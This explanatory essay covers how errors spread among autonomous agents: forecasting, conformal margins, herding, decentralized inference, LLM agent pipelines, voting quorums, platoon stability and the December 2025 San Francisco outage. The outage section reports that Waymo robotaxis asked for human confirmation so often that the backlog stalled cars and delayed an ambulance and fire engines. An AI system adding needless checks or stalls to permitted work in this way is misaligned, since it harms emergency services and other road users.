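| Model | Most likely forecast has the right order | At least one forecast has the right order | A feasible order is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 74.0% | 89.3% | 69.8% |
| Constant velocity | 80.6% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Oracle | 86.0% | 100% | 18.6% |

AgentFormer, a neural network, returned five joint forecasts. The constant-velocity model assumes that every vehicle keeps its current speed and heading, so it returns only one forecast and always misses a feasible order. The oracle is given the vehicles' true paths but not their speeds along them. Even the oracle missed some feasible orders, because five forecasts can't cover every combination when many vehicles cross paths.

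The 69.8% figure probably makes AgentFormer look more dangerous than it is. An order counts as missing even if it is very unlikely, and the rate rose as the vehicles got closer and one order became obvious. More worryingly, in 4 of the 41 pairs, AgentFormer's most likely forecast still had the wrong order at the last moment when both orders were feasible. In 2 pairs, none of its five forecasts had the right order.

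The usual distance measure would not have revealed the problem. AgentFormer's best joint forecast had an average error of 2.86 m, the lowest of the models tested, compared with 3.64 m for constant velocity. But 41 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably. The forecasts also never controlled a vehicle, so the study doesn't show how often a missing order would have caused a collision.

### When a safety margin changes the data

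Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only while new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones. But a planner that uses the corrected uncertainty behaves differently, so other agents may no longer behave as they did in the held-out cases. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The car's plan depends on the size of the region around a pedestrian, but the plan also affects how the pedestrian moves and therefore how large the region should be.

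Suppose B's engineers record encounters in which B leaves no extra margin, and find that 95% of its errors in forecasting C are below 1 m. They therefore add a 1 m margin. But suppose each metre of margin makes C harder to predict, raising the margin needed for 95% coverage by 0.5 m. B now needs 1.5 m. Repeatedly recalibrating on new data raises the margin to 1.5 m, then 1.75 m, and eventually to about 2 m. If each metre of margin instead raised the requirement by 1.2 m, no margin would be large enough.

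Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, propose repeating the calibration until the margins settle:

1. Run the agents without any margin for forecast errors and record a batch of encounters.
2. In each encounter, find the largest forecast error at one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on up to ten.
3. Use conformal prediction to turn these errors into a new margin for each step.
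4. Move most of the way from the old margin to the new one.
5. Run the agents with the updated margins, record another batch, and repeat from step 2 until the margins barely change.

Step 4 uses the formula

q_next = (1 − γ) × q_old + γ × q_new

where q is the margin and γ was 0.8 or 0.9 in the main experiments. A smaller γ makes each change more gradual.

Binny and Dixit prove that the repeated calibration, without the smoothing in step 4, converges to a single stable result if

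L_MPC × L_CP < 1

Here L_MPC limits how much the encounters change when the margin changes, and L_CP limits how much the calibrated margin changes when the encounters do. In the example with B and C, the combined effect is 0.5. The condition is harder to meet when a small change in margin makes an agent switch from going first to waiting, because the switch can change the encounters abruptly.

They tested the method in simulations where vehicles crossed a circular area, usually towards roughly opposite points. Only one vehicle used the margins in the two-vehicle simulations, while all of them did in the three-vehicle simulations. The one-time method calibrated with 1,000 encounters, while the repeated methods used 250 in each of four rounds. One of the repeated methods also retrained the predictor in every round. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds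 and no collision occurred.

| Vehicles and method | Collisions | Positions outside the region | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Two, calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Two, repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Two, repeated calibration and retraining | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three, no margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Three, calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
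| Three, repeated calibration | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, repeated calibration and retraining | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The target was for at most 15% of positions to fall outside the region with two vehicles, and at most 10% with three. One-time calibration produced regions that were far too large with two vehicles, where some runs ended in a standoff, and far too small with three. Multiplying every margin by the same safety factor would have made one of these problems worse.

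With two vehicles, repeated calibration succeeded more often than one-time calibration because it avoided standoffs. But it had one collision in 200 test runs, and three when the predictor was retrained, while one-time calibration had none. Whether repeated calibration is worthwhile depends on how much worse a collision is than a standoff.

With three vehicles, repeated calibration alone didn't increase successes. The paper's headline improvement of 9.6% comes from the version with retraining and is the relative increase from 88.5% to 97.0%. Without retraining, the margins started changing again when the researchers continued past the stopping point. That weakens the safety guarantee for this version, because the guarantee applies to margins that have settled.

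The early rounds can be dangerous too. With two vehicles and no retraining, 42.5% of runs in the initial round ended in a collision. The rate fell to zero after the first calibration but rose to 6.5% after the second. Engineers would therefore have to run these rounds in simulation, and the results would depend on whether the simulated agents react like real ones.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead start with a large margin and try to keep the guarantee valid after every update. They calculate how far a change in the car's plan could shift the pedestrian's path and add that distance to the newly measured margin. For example, suppose the car starts with a margin of 2 m and the new data support 1.2 m. If the next plan could shift the pedestrian by at most 0.3 m, the new margin would be 1.5 m.

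This is a safer way to collect data, but it requires a limit on how strongly pedestrians react, which may be hard to establish. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies a similar approach to teams of cooperating robots. Such a limit is presumably easier to establish when engineers know the software of every robot in the team.

### Wrong beliefs about what others want

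An agent can also make a bad forecast because it is wrong about another agent's aims or circumstances. *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that each plan for the whole group, carry out their own part and assume that the others will carry out theirs. If the agents start from different assumptions, their parts won't fit together.

They use a network game, in which each player's cost depends on its own action and the actions of its neighbours. When each action is a single number, player i's cost is

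J_i = ½u_i² − u_i × (Σ_j P_ij u_j + ε_i)

u_i is player i's action, P_ij is how strongly player j's action affects player i, and ε_i is an outside influence, which economists call a shock. A negative cost is a benefit. For example, u_i could be how fast a warehouse robot works, and ε_i the demand for its work.

Each player calculates a Nash equilibrium, a set of actions from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The game-to-real gap is the player's actual cost minus the cost it predicted:

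gap_i = J_i(actual actions) − J_i(actions predicted by i)

If the players agree about P but disagree about the shocks, the gap is limited by

gap_i ≤ δ × ‖ε⁽ⁱ⁾‖ × Σ_{j≠i} ‖P_ij‖ / σ_min(I − P)²

where δ is the largest disagreement between any two players and ε⁽ⁱ⁾ is player i's own estimate of all the shocks. The number σ_min(I − P) is the smallest singular value of that matrix. It is close to zero when effects can travel around the network with little loss, which makes the limit very large.

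An example used in one of their proofs shows how this works. Imagine three robots in a ring, each helped by the work of the robot before it with a weight of 0.9. Every robot correctly knows that its own shock is 0.9 but assumes that the other two have shocks of 1. Each calculates that it should work at a pace of 9.63 and that the robot before it will work at 9.70. In fact, all three work at 9.63, so each robot's gap is

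9.63 × 0.9 × 0.07 ≈ 0.61

The general formula gives a limit of about 21, far above the actual gap here. If the weight rises to 0.99, the actual gap rises to 6.4. Ferguson and colleagues prove that even a tiny disagreement can cause an arbitrarily large gap in some networks.

The growing gap is less alarming than it sounds in this example, because the robots' predicted benefits grow even faster. The gap therefore falls from 1.3% of the predicted benefit to about 0.14%. A gap also doesn't mean that the mistake did harm. Here, the robots' shared mistake made them work harder, which helped them all. With a weight of 0.9, each robot receives a benefit of 45.8. If all three had known the true shocks, they would have worked at a pace of 9 and received only 40.5. For cars, an unexpected result can be much more serious, because a space in traffic that turns out slightly smaller than planned may be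 too small.

The researchers also found that the most influential player isn't always the most important one to understand. In a network of ten players, player 5 scored highest on a standard measure of influence, but player 4's gap was larger when it was wrong about player 3's shock (3.78) than when it was equally wrong about player 5's (3.11). An agent that can check only one of its assumptions should therefore consider how each player's actions reach it through the network.

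### Vessels in Amsterdam's canals

An agent can avoid some wrong assumptions if others tell it where they are going. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based MPC with Learned Local Goal Predictions* (Jansma, Trevisan et al., 2023) tested this in simulations of four autonomous vessels on maps of real canals in Amsterdam. Every vessel ran the same planner, which sampled 4,500 possible sequences of movements for the whole group over the next ten seconds. Each vessel then carried out the first step of its own planned movements and planned again.

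To do this, the planner needed to know each vessel's goal for the next few seconds. The researchers compared three ways of getting it: assuming constant velocity, using a learned predictor, and receiving the true goal from the other vessel. These are the totals across all the canals they tested:

| Source of goals | Successes at narrow junctions | Collisions there | Standoffs there | Successes with more space |
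|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 54 of 60 | 6 | 0 | 194 of 200 |
| Learned predictor | 58 of 60 | 0 | 2 | 193 of 200 |
| Communicated goals | 60 of 60 | 0 | 0 | 195 of 200 |

Communication helped most at the narrow junctions. Where vessels had more space, all three methods did about equally well, because the vessels mostly sailed straight towards their goals. Even at the junctions, the learned predictor did nearly as well as communication, although 60 runs are too few to measure such small differences precisely.

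How the planner used the forecasts mattered more. In another 100 runs with more space, one planner treated the other vessels' predicted paths as occupied and ignored its own effect on them. It succeeded 72 times and had 27 collisions. With the same learned predictor, the group planner succeeded 97 times and had 2 collisions. The simpler planner often failed to find a safe path when one existed, and its vessel then drifted into another vessel.

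This test favoured the group planner, which assumes that the other vessels plan in the same way and will help avoid a collision, as they did here. The predictor had also learned from vessels controlled by a version of the same planner. A human skipper who doesn't give way could make both the forecast and the plan wrong.

### Announcing a plan and changing it

Telling others what an agent intends to do is most useful when its current motion doesn't already make that clear. In the study by Hugenholtz and colleagues, assuming constant velocity correctly predicted which vehicle would go first about 81% of the time, so a truthful message about the order could have corrected only the remaining 19%. These are probably some of the most important cases, and a message can settle them before either vehicle has to brake.

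The message must also arrive in time, and the sender must keep to its plan. Jansma and colleagues gave the vessels perfect knowledge of each other's goals, so their results don't show what happens when a vessel changes its announced goal.

Suppose B relies on a wrong report from A and plans to complete its turn without stopping. B tells C this plan, and C follows more closely as a result. B then sees the cyclist and brakes. C may now be in more danger than if B had said nothing, because C's own forecast might have allowed for some chance that B would brake.

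Even rare changes to B's plan can outweigh the benefit of a message. If relying on the plan saves C one second, and an unexpected change does as much harm as a 200-second delay, C should rely on the plan only if B changes it less than about 0.5% of the time. Fast corrections help. If B changes its plan every 20 seconds on average and each correction takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, C has the wrong plan only 1% of the time. But this 1% includes the first moments after B discovers a hazard, when C most needs the correction.

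B's message should therefore include how long its plan is valid and what could change it, such as a cyclist appearing from behind the van. C should treat the message as evidence about B's future path and still allow for some chance that B will brake suddenly. C could estimate that chance from how often cars have kept to their announced plans, although that rate may change once other cars start relying on the announcements.

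Changing plans can also cause a standoff. Suppose B and C both announce that they will go first. Each receives the other's message and decides to wait, then hears that the other is waiting and decides to go. A fixed rule, such as giving way to the car on the right, can end this cycle, as long as both cars agree on which of them is on the right.

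## How a group settles on a wrong decision

A group of agents needs evidence to decide which of two roads is open, whereas a right-of-way rule is enough to settle which of two cars goes first. The agents often get part of that evidence by watching or asking each other. Their choice of road is either right or wrong, unlike an average of several position estimates, which can be slightly wrong and still useful.

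### Copying the agent in front

Suppose delivery robots arrive one at a time at a fork between two corridors. A fallen shelf, hidden around a corner, blocks one corridor, and at the start it is equally likely to be in either. Each robot's sensor correctly identifies the open corridor 70% of the time, independently of the other robots' sensors. Each robot also sees which corridor every earlier robot took, but not what the earlier robots' sensors indicated or whether those robots got through.

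Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, analysed this kind of situation for people. If every robot makes the best use of what it knows, the choices go as follows:

1. The first robot follows its sensor.
2. The second robot goes the same way if its sensor agrees. If its sensor disagrees, the evidence is balanced and it tosses a coin.
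3. If the first two robots went different ways, their choices cancel out, and the third robot follows its own sensor as the first one did.
4. If the first two went the same way, the third robot follows them, whatever its sensor indicates.

The third robot's best choice is to follow the first two, even if its own sensor points right. The first two robots both go left 59.5% of the time when the left corridor is open and 19.5% of the time when it is blocked, so their choices give odds of about 3.1 to 1 in favour of left. A sensor that points right gives odds of only 2.3 to 1 in favour of right. The third robot therefore goes left whatever its sensor shows, and its choice reveals nothing about its sensor reading. The fourth robot has no more evidence than the third had, so it also goes left, as does every robot after it.

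For sensors that are right with probability p, the chance that the group eventually locks onto the wrong corridor is

wrong = (1 − p)(2 − p) / (2 × (1 − p + p²))

With p = 0.7, a long line of robots settles on the wrong decision 24.7% of the time, only slightly better than the 30% error rate of a single robot with no one to watch. The probability that the line has locked into a decision, right or wrong, is 79% after two robots and 96% after four. If 21 robots instead pooled their sensor readings and went with the majority, they would be wrong only 2.6% of the time.

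Economists call this an informational cascade, but "herding" is clearer here because it is an error cascade only if the first choices were wrong. Herding can also cause severe overconfidence. A robot that sees 99 others go left should be about 75% sure that left is open, the same as if it had seen only two. If it counted them as 99 independent reports, it would be practically certain.

### What breaks a herd

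The 25% figure is very sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. For example, if a robot with balanced evidence follows its own sensor instead of tossing a coin, its choice always reveals its reading, and the failure rate falls to 15.5%.

Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that later agents do better if the first is slightly less accurate than they are. Suppose the first robot's sensor is right 71% of the time and the others' sensors are right 70% of the time. The second robot then always copies the first, the rest do the same, and the group is wrong 29% of the time. If the first sensor is right only 69% of the time, the second robot relies on its own, and the group's error rate falls to about 20%. Sending the most accurate robot first could therefore be a mistake if the others can see only where it goes.

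Agents' actions also reveal less of what they know when there are only two options. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that with a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the right one. A car that slows from 50 to 42 km/h gives the car behind more information than one that can only stop or go.

The simplest remedy is to share evidence instead of actions. A sensor reading here takes one bit, the same as a choice of corridor. Robots that share readings make the same choices as before until the point where a herd would start. After that, every new reading still adds to the shared evidence, so enough contrary readings will eventually reverse the group's choice. As with numerical estimates, this works well only if the errors are independent.

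A herd is also easy to break with outside information, because it rests on the evidence of so few agents. Even a public report slightly less reliable than one robot's sensor is enough to make the next robot consult its own sensor again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, when signals are right 75% of the time, the group has an 81% chance of being in the correct herd by the 1,000th agent without public reports, 86% with an average of one report per 1,000 agents, and 98% with ten. A camera beyond the corner or a robot returning from the blocked corridor could provide such a report.

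The model therefore doesn't show that agents who watch each other usually go wrong. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), concludes that learning from others can combine information efficiently or stop completely. Herding is most worrying where agents act quickly, have few options and don't see how earlier choices turned out.

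### When evidence has to travel

Agents that share evidence still have to wait for it to arrive. *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are trying to work out which of several hypotheses is true. Each agent makes a new observation in every round and exchanges information only with its neighbours. The paper compares these agents with a central computer that receives every observation immediately.

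Earlier work had shown that the errors of both systems can shrink at the same exponential rate, which suggested that the difference between them would eventually stop mattering. Carpentiero and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Even with the best possible method, an agent's probability of error stays higher than the central computer's by a constant factor. For two hypotheses with the symmetry of their main example, the factor for agent k is

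loss_k = exp(Σ_j d_jk × r_j)

Here d_jk is the number of agents that must relay a message from agent j to agent k, so it is zero for neighbours. The number r_j measures how much each observation by agent j reduces the group's probability of error. The sum is the evidence still on its way to agent k.

One of their examples has 25 agents in a ring, where each receives messages from only one neighbour. The observations are very noisy: the two hypotheses shift their average by only about a third of a standard deviation, which makes r equal to 0.0125 for every agent. The distances add up to 1 + 2 + … + 23 = 276, so the loss is exp(3.45), or about 31. (The paper describes the gap as about two orders of magnitude, which is more than its formula gives.)

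The loss can be pictured as a delay, which in this example is the average of the distances, about 11 rounds. If the cars exchanged ten messages a second, each would be 1.1 seconds behind the central computer, and a car at 50 km/h travels 15 m in that time. The gap doesn't shrink over time, because the central computer also keeps collecting data.

The delay depends heavily on the network's layout. With 50 agents, it would be 23.5 rounds in a ring but only about 1.8 in the kind of random network the researchers tested, where messages can take shortcuts.

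Estimates of a number don't have this problem in the long run. If 11 of 1,000 observations are missing, the variance of an average rises by about 1%, and the difference shrinks as more data arrive. But each observation cuts the probability of choosing the wrong hypothesis by roughly the same factor, so missing 11 multiplies that probability by about the same amount however many observations the agent has.

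The loss is irreducible, but it is often less serious than that word suggests. If the central computer is wrong once in a billion decisions, an agent in the ring is wrong 31 times in a billion, which may be acceptable. The delay matters more when agents must decide within a few rounds, although the exact formula describes what happens after many rounds. The theorem also assumes that observations are independent and that agents interpret their own data correctly. An overconfident sensor would add to the loss.

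Distance does the most harm when it separates an agent from the best-informed members of the group. Carpentiero and colleagues simulated 50 agents and three hypotheses. Forty-five of the agents could distinguish the first hypothesis from the other two but could not tell those two apart, and only five could distinguish all three. Similarly, 45 cars might detect that something was in the road while only five could tell a cyclist from a pedestrian. The loss of one of the 45 agents was higher in a network where the five best-informed agents were far away than in one where they were its immediate neighbours. When they were neighbours, their evidence arrived without delay, so none of the loss came from them.

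To reach the limit, agents must label each piece of evidence with its source and pass it on separately. Many existing methods instead have each agent keep a single running belief and average it with its neighbours' beliefs. This saves memory and bandwidth but can count the same evidence more than once, and in the two-hypothesis example such methods generally do worse than the limit.

### A wrong answer as the next agent's premise

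In groups of language-model agents, one agent often starts from another's conclusion. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) studied a pipeline in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the task after seeing that answer, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak filled these roles with different combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave them 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and school exams.

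The later agents corrected many errors when the first agent was weak. On the exam questions, GPT-4o's first answer was wrong 40% of the time, but the final answer was wrong only 16% of the time, averaged over the two sequences it led. When Gemini, a stronger agent, went first, the error rate barely fell, from 7.4% for the first answer to 7.2% for the final one.

A wrong premise may also have misled a capable reviewer. Gemini answered 84.5% of the logic questions correctly by itself, but the sequence in which it reviewed GPT-4o's and Claude's work got 80.6%. On the exam questions, the figures were 92.4% and 90.9%. This is only weak evidence, because the differences are small and the prompts weren't the same, but it fits the herding model, in which an agent can do worse by giving weight to what came before.

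Barrak's main result is that a structured handoff, with a consistent format and a record of each step, raised accuracy by up to 36 points. The largest gain was for three copies of Claude on the programming questions, where accuracy rose from 61% to 98%. The new prompt or answer format seems to have helped the first agent directly, and most of the gain probably has nothing to do with catching errors. Claude got 54% of these questions right when it worked alone, but 96% as planner in the structured version, before any other agent had seen its answer. On the logic questions, the structured handoff changed accuracy by less than four points in nearly every case.

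Newer models have since replaced all three, and most real tasks don't come with five answers to choose from, so the exact error rates matter less than Barrak's method. He recorded each agent's answer, not just the final one, so he could see where an error began and whether any agent corrected it.

### Several votes from one observation

One agent's error can mislead a group even when the agents vote instead of deciding in sequence. Suppose five cars vote on whether a side street is clear, and three of them know about it only from car A. If A missed a cyclist there, all three may vote "clear" and form a majority.

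*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) examines AI agents that vote to approve changes to computer systems. It proposes counting the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough voters to approve an action. If approval takes three of five votes and three voters read the same out-of-date data feed, that number is one, and it can be one for a group of any size.

Sharing a feed can greatly increase the risk of a wrong decision. Suppose a feed is out of date 1% of the time, and everyone who reads it at those times votes wrongly. If three of five voters share that feed, the group will approve a wrong action at least 1% of the time. If all five had independent feeds, a wrong decision would require at least three feeds to be out of date at once, which would happen about once in 100,000 votes.

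Adding more voters doesn't help if three votes are still enough, because the same three can still approve the action. Requiring four votes would help, since a second fault would then have to mislead another voter. Giving the voters separate sources would also help. He and Yu point out that three copies of one model with separate feeds protect against an error in one feed, while three different models reading the same feed do not. The three copies could still fail together because of a flaw in the model, so a group needs different models as well as separate sources to protect against both kinds of fault.

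The count includes only faults that someone has thought to list. Two voters may use different services that both draw on the same database, and discovering this lowers the count from two to one. A voter that reads bad data may also detect the problem, so a low count shows only that one fault could be enough. He and Yu support the argument with proofs and simulations, but not with failures from real systems.

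He and Yu's companion paper, *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), adds a distinction that is also useful for cars. Mistaken voters are dangerous when they agree on the same wrong answer. If they choose different wrong answers, the group usually fails to agree and nothing happens.

### When every car asks for help

An agent that isn't sure what to do can ask a person. This avoids the wrong decisions that herding or voting can produce, but if many agents share a few helpers, one agent's question can delay the answer to another's. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one of the failures of multi-agent systems.

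San Francisco had such a failure on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo robotaxis stopped at the dark lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask the company's staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars.

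City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Some cars must have stopped more than once, because Waymo had only a little over 800 in the whole Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). A hearing summary from the county transportation authority (SFCTA, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*) lists at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage.

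The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m.

The backlog explanation comes from Waymo, which has the records but also an interest in how people read them. An early Axios report, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), raised the possibility that some cars had lost contact with the staff because the outage also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo's account doesn't mention lost connections, but both problems could have occurred.

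Neither explanation involves a detection error that spread from car to car. According to Waymo, the cars recognised the dark signals and had the rule for handling them. Each request for confirmation was reasonable by itself, but excess caution and limited capacity caused delays. The cars slowed each other down without exchanging messages because they were all waiting for the same people to respond.

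### A queue of 200 cars

A hypothetical fleet shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 200 cars share 10 operators, who each take one minute to answer a request. On a normal day, each car drives for 100 minutes between requests, so the operators receive about two requests a minute. They can handle ten, so cars rarely have to wait.

In a power outage, each moving car requests help every ten minutes. If all 200 kept moving, they would send 20 requests a minute, twice what the operators can handle. The queue grows until only 100 cars are moving, which together send ten requests a minute. Of the 100 stopped cars, operators are helping 10 and the other 90 are waiting.

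When demand exceeds capacity, the number of stopped cars is

stopped = N − c × T / s

where N is the number of cars, c the number of operators, T the driving time between requests and s the time to answer one.

| Driving time between requests | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | about 2 | 1 minute |
| 30 minutes | about 7 | about 1 minute |
| 15 minutes | 50 | 5 minutes |
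| 10 minutes | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 150 | 15 minutes |

The operators cope well until the driving time falls below about 20 minutes, and then the number of stopped cars rises steeply. A company could run its fleet for years without finding this limit.

Stopped cars can also create more requests for help, because when they block a junction, other cars reach an unfamiliar situation sooner. A drop in driving time from 15 to 10 minutes would double the number of stopped cars from 50 to 100, and those cars would block more junctions. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that pictures of the San Francisco outage show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. An operator who answers requests in order could spend a minute on a car that can't move because other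 cars still block it.

In this example, if requests and answering times vary randomly, halving the number of requests from moving cars would reduce the number of stopped cars from 100 to about 15. Halving the time per answer would have the same effect, while doubling the number of operators would leave about 21 cars stopped.

After the outage, Waymo chose to reduce the requests by sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This seems sensible because one message can replace many separate requests, but it also removes some checks. If the cars' confidence at dark junctions is too high, they will make mistakes that a person would have caught. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes the robotics researcher Missy Cummings, who wants federal rules that guarantee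 backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would keep the checks, but companies would have to pay people who are rarely needed.

Companies can also take cars off the road before the queue forms. On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in the Bay Area, and Waymo paused its service at around 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company had tracked the storm and already reduced its fleet. The pause was deliberate and had a known cause, although one car still blocked a flooded junction and water or some other fault disabled another. The stop a day earlier was also deliberate and had a known cause, as California's regulator had ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company linked that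 order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

Withdrawing cars early may reduce service less than expected. In the hypothetical outage, only 100 cars are moving when 200 are on the road. If the company withdrew 90 of them, about 95 of the remaining 110 would be moving and about 15 would be stopped. Passengers would have almost as many working taxis, with 85 fewer cars stopped in the road.

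## How an error spreads through platoons and formations

The stalled robotaxis in San Francisco got in each other's way by standing still, but a moving car can also disturb the cars behind it. If B brakes for an object that isn't there, C slows down, and then so does the car behind C. How each car follows the one ahead determines whether the disturbance fades or grows as it passes back through the line.

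### String stability

A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance doesn't grow from one car to the next. This is a stronger requirement than ordinary stability, which only means that each car eventually settles down behind a steady leader.

Suppose each car sets its acceleration by a simple rule:

acceleration = k_p × (gap − desired gap) + k_v × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

desired gap = d + h × own speed

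Here d is a fixed distance, and h is a time gap in seconds, which makes the car leave more room at higher speeds. The numbers k_p and k_v set how strongly it reacts. If the speed of the car ahead rises and falls in a regular wave with frequency ω, the follower's speed does the same, but the wave is G times as large:

G² = (k_p² + k_v²ω²) / ((k_p − ω²)² + (k_v + k_p h)²ω²)

The line is string stable if G is at most 1 at every frequency. For this rule, that means

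k_p h² + 2 k_v h ≥ 2

With k_p = 0.25 and k_v = 0.5, the time gap must be at least 1.46 seconds. Cars that keep a fixed distance (h = 0) and respond only to the car ahead cannot meet the condition with any values of k_p and k_v.

Suppose the lead car's speed varies by 0.1 m/s either way, with one full wave every 15 seconds. The followers' speeds then vary by these amounts, in m/s:

| Time gap | 1st follower | 2nd follower | 5th follower | 10th follower |
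|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s (fixed distance) | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 4.6 |
| 1 s | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 s | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A time gap of one second fails the condition, though it looks nearly safe in the table. At that gap, a slower wave, with a period of 22 seconds, grows by almost 6% per car.

A constant perception error does little harm here. If C always overestimates its gap by 0.6 m, it follows 0.6 m closer. An error that comes and goes is worse, because it changes C's speed. If C briefly underestimates B's speed by 0.5 m/s, the rule makes C slow down needlessly at 0.25 m/s², and the cars behind have to respond.

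C's tracker could smooth out such errors by using a longer history, but this makes its estimates older. If it fits a straight line through two seconds of detections, the slope gives B's speed about one second ago. If C's whole response is that late, some waves more than double from one car to the next, even with a time gap of two seconds. With a delay of half a second, the line remains string stable. More smoothing can therefore make the line as a whole more dangerous, even though each car's speed estimate is less noisy.

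### Agents that follow several neighbours

Drones in a formation often respond to several neighbours at once, and cars in a platoon can do so by radio. Control engineers study such groups with a consensus model, in which each agent moves towards its neighbours' states. Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, use it for agents that are trying to agree on a time to meet. The state x_i is agent i's current choice of time, and it changes as follows:

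dx_i = Σ_j k_ij × (x_j(t − τ) − x_i(t − τ)) dt + b dw_i

Here k_ij is the strength of the link between agents i and j, and τ is the delay. The last term adds an independent random disturbance of strength b to each agent. An agent compares its neighbours' old states with its own old state, so it doesn't account for its most recent corrections.

The graph Laplacian, L, puts all the links into one table with a row and a column for each agent. The diagonal holds the total strength of each agent's links, and every other entry is minus the strength of the link between two agents, or zero if they have none. Four agents in a line, with links of strength 1, have the Laplacian

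| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by the agents' states gives each agent's total disagreement with its neighbours. If the states are 0, 3, 1 and 1, the second agent's total is 2 × 3 − 0 − 1 = 5, so its state falls at a rate of 5.

The eigenvalues of L, written λ, are the rates at which different patterns of disagreement die away when there is no delay. One eigenvalue is always zero, because nothing pulls the group back if all its members shift together. For the line, the other three are 0.59, 2 and 3.41. The pattern that dies away most slowly, at rate 0.59, has one end of the line high and the other low. If every agent is linked to every other, all three are 4.

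With a delay, the group settles down only if the largest eigenvalue satisfies

λ_max × τ < π / 2

If times are in seconds, the limit on the delay is 0.46 s for the line and 0.39 s for the fully linked group. Below the limit, random disturbances still keep the agents slightly apart. The variances of their distances from the group average add up to

total variance = Σ_k (b² / 2λ_k) × cos(λ_k τ) / (1 − sin(λ_k τ))

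where the sum leaves out the zero eigenvalue. With b = 1, this gives:

| Delay | Line of four | Four agents, all linked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 s | 1.64 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 s | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| 0.35 s | 2.36 | 4.38 |

The extra links cut the variance by 70% when there is no delay, but nearly double it when the delay is 0.35 s. A fully linked agent corrects its distance from the average at a rate of 4 per second, so in the 0.35 s before it sees the effect of its first correction, it moves 1.4 times as far as it needed to.

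The combined strength of the links causes the problem more than their number does. Each pattern's variance is smallest when λτ is about 0.74. At a delay of 0.35 s, the fully linked group reaches that value if the strength of each link is reduced from 1 to 0.53. Its total variance is then 1.61, well below that of the line. Engineers who know the delay can therefore keep the extra links and make each agent respond to them less strongly.

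### Value-at-risk

A variance doesn't directly tell an engineer how close two cars will get on a bad day. Value-at-risk, a measure from finance, does. For a gap between two cars, the value-at-risk at 10% is the distance that the gap falls below 10% of the time. The average value-at-risk is the average gap during that worst 10%. If the gap has a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation σ, they are

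value-at-risk = r − 1.28σ

average value-at-risk = r − 1.755σ

For a mean of 20 m and a standard deviation of 4 m, these are 14.9 m and 13.0 m.

The average is generally more informative because it reflects how bad the worst cases are. If 1% of moments brought a collision instead of a slightly short gap, the value-at-risk at 10% could stay the same while the average fell. But with a normal distribution, the mean and standard deviation determine both numbers, so switching from one to the other adds no information.

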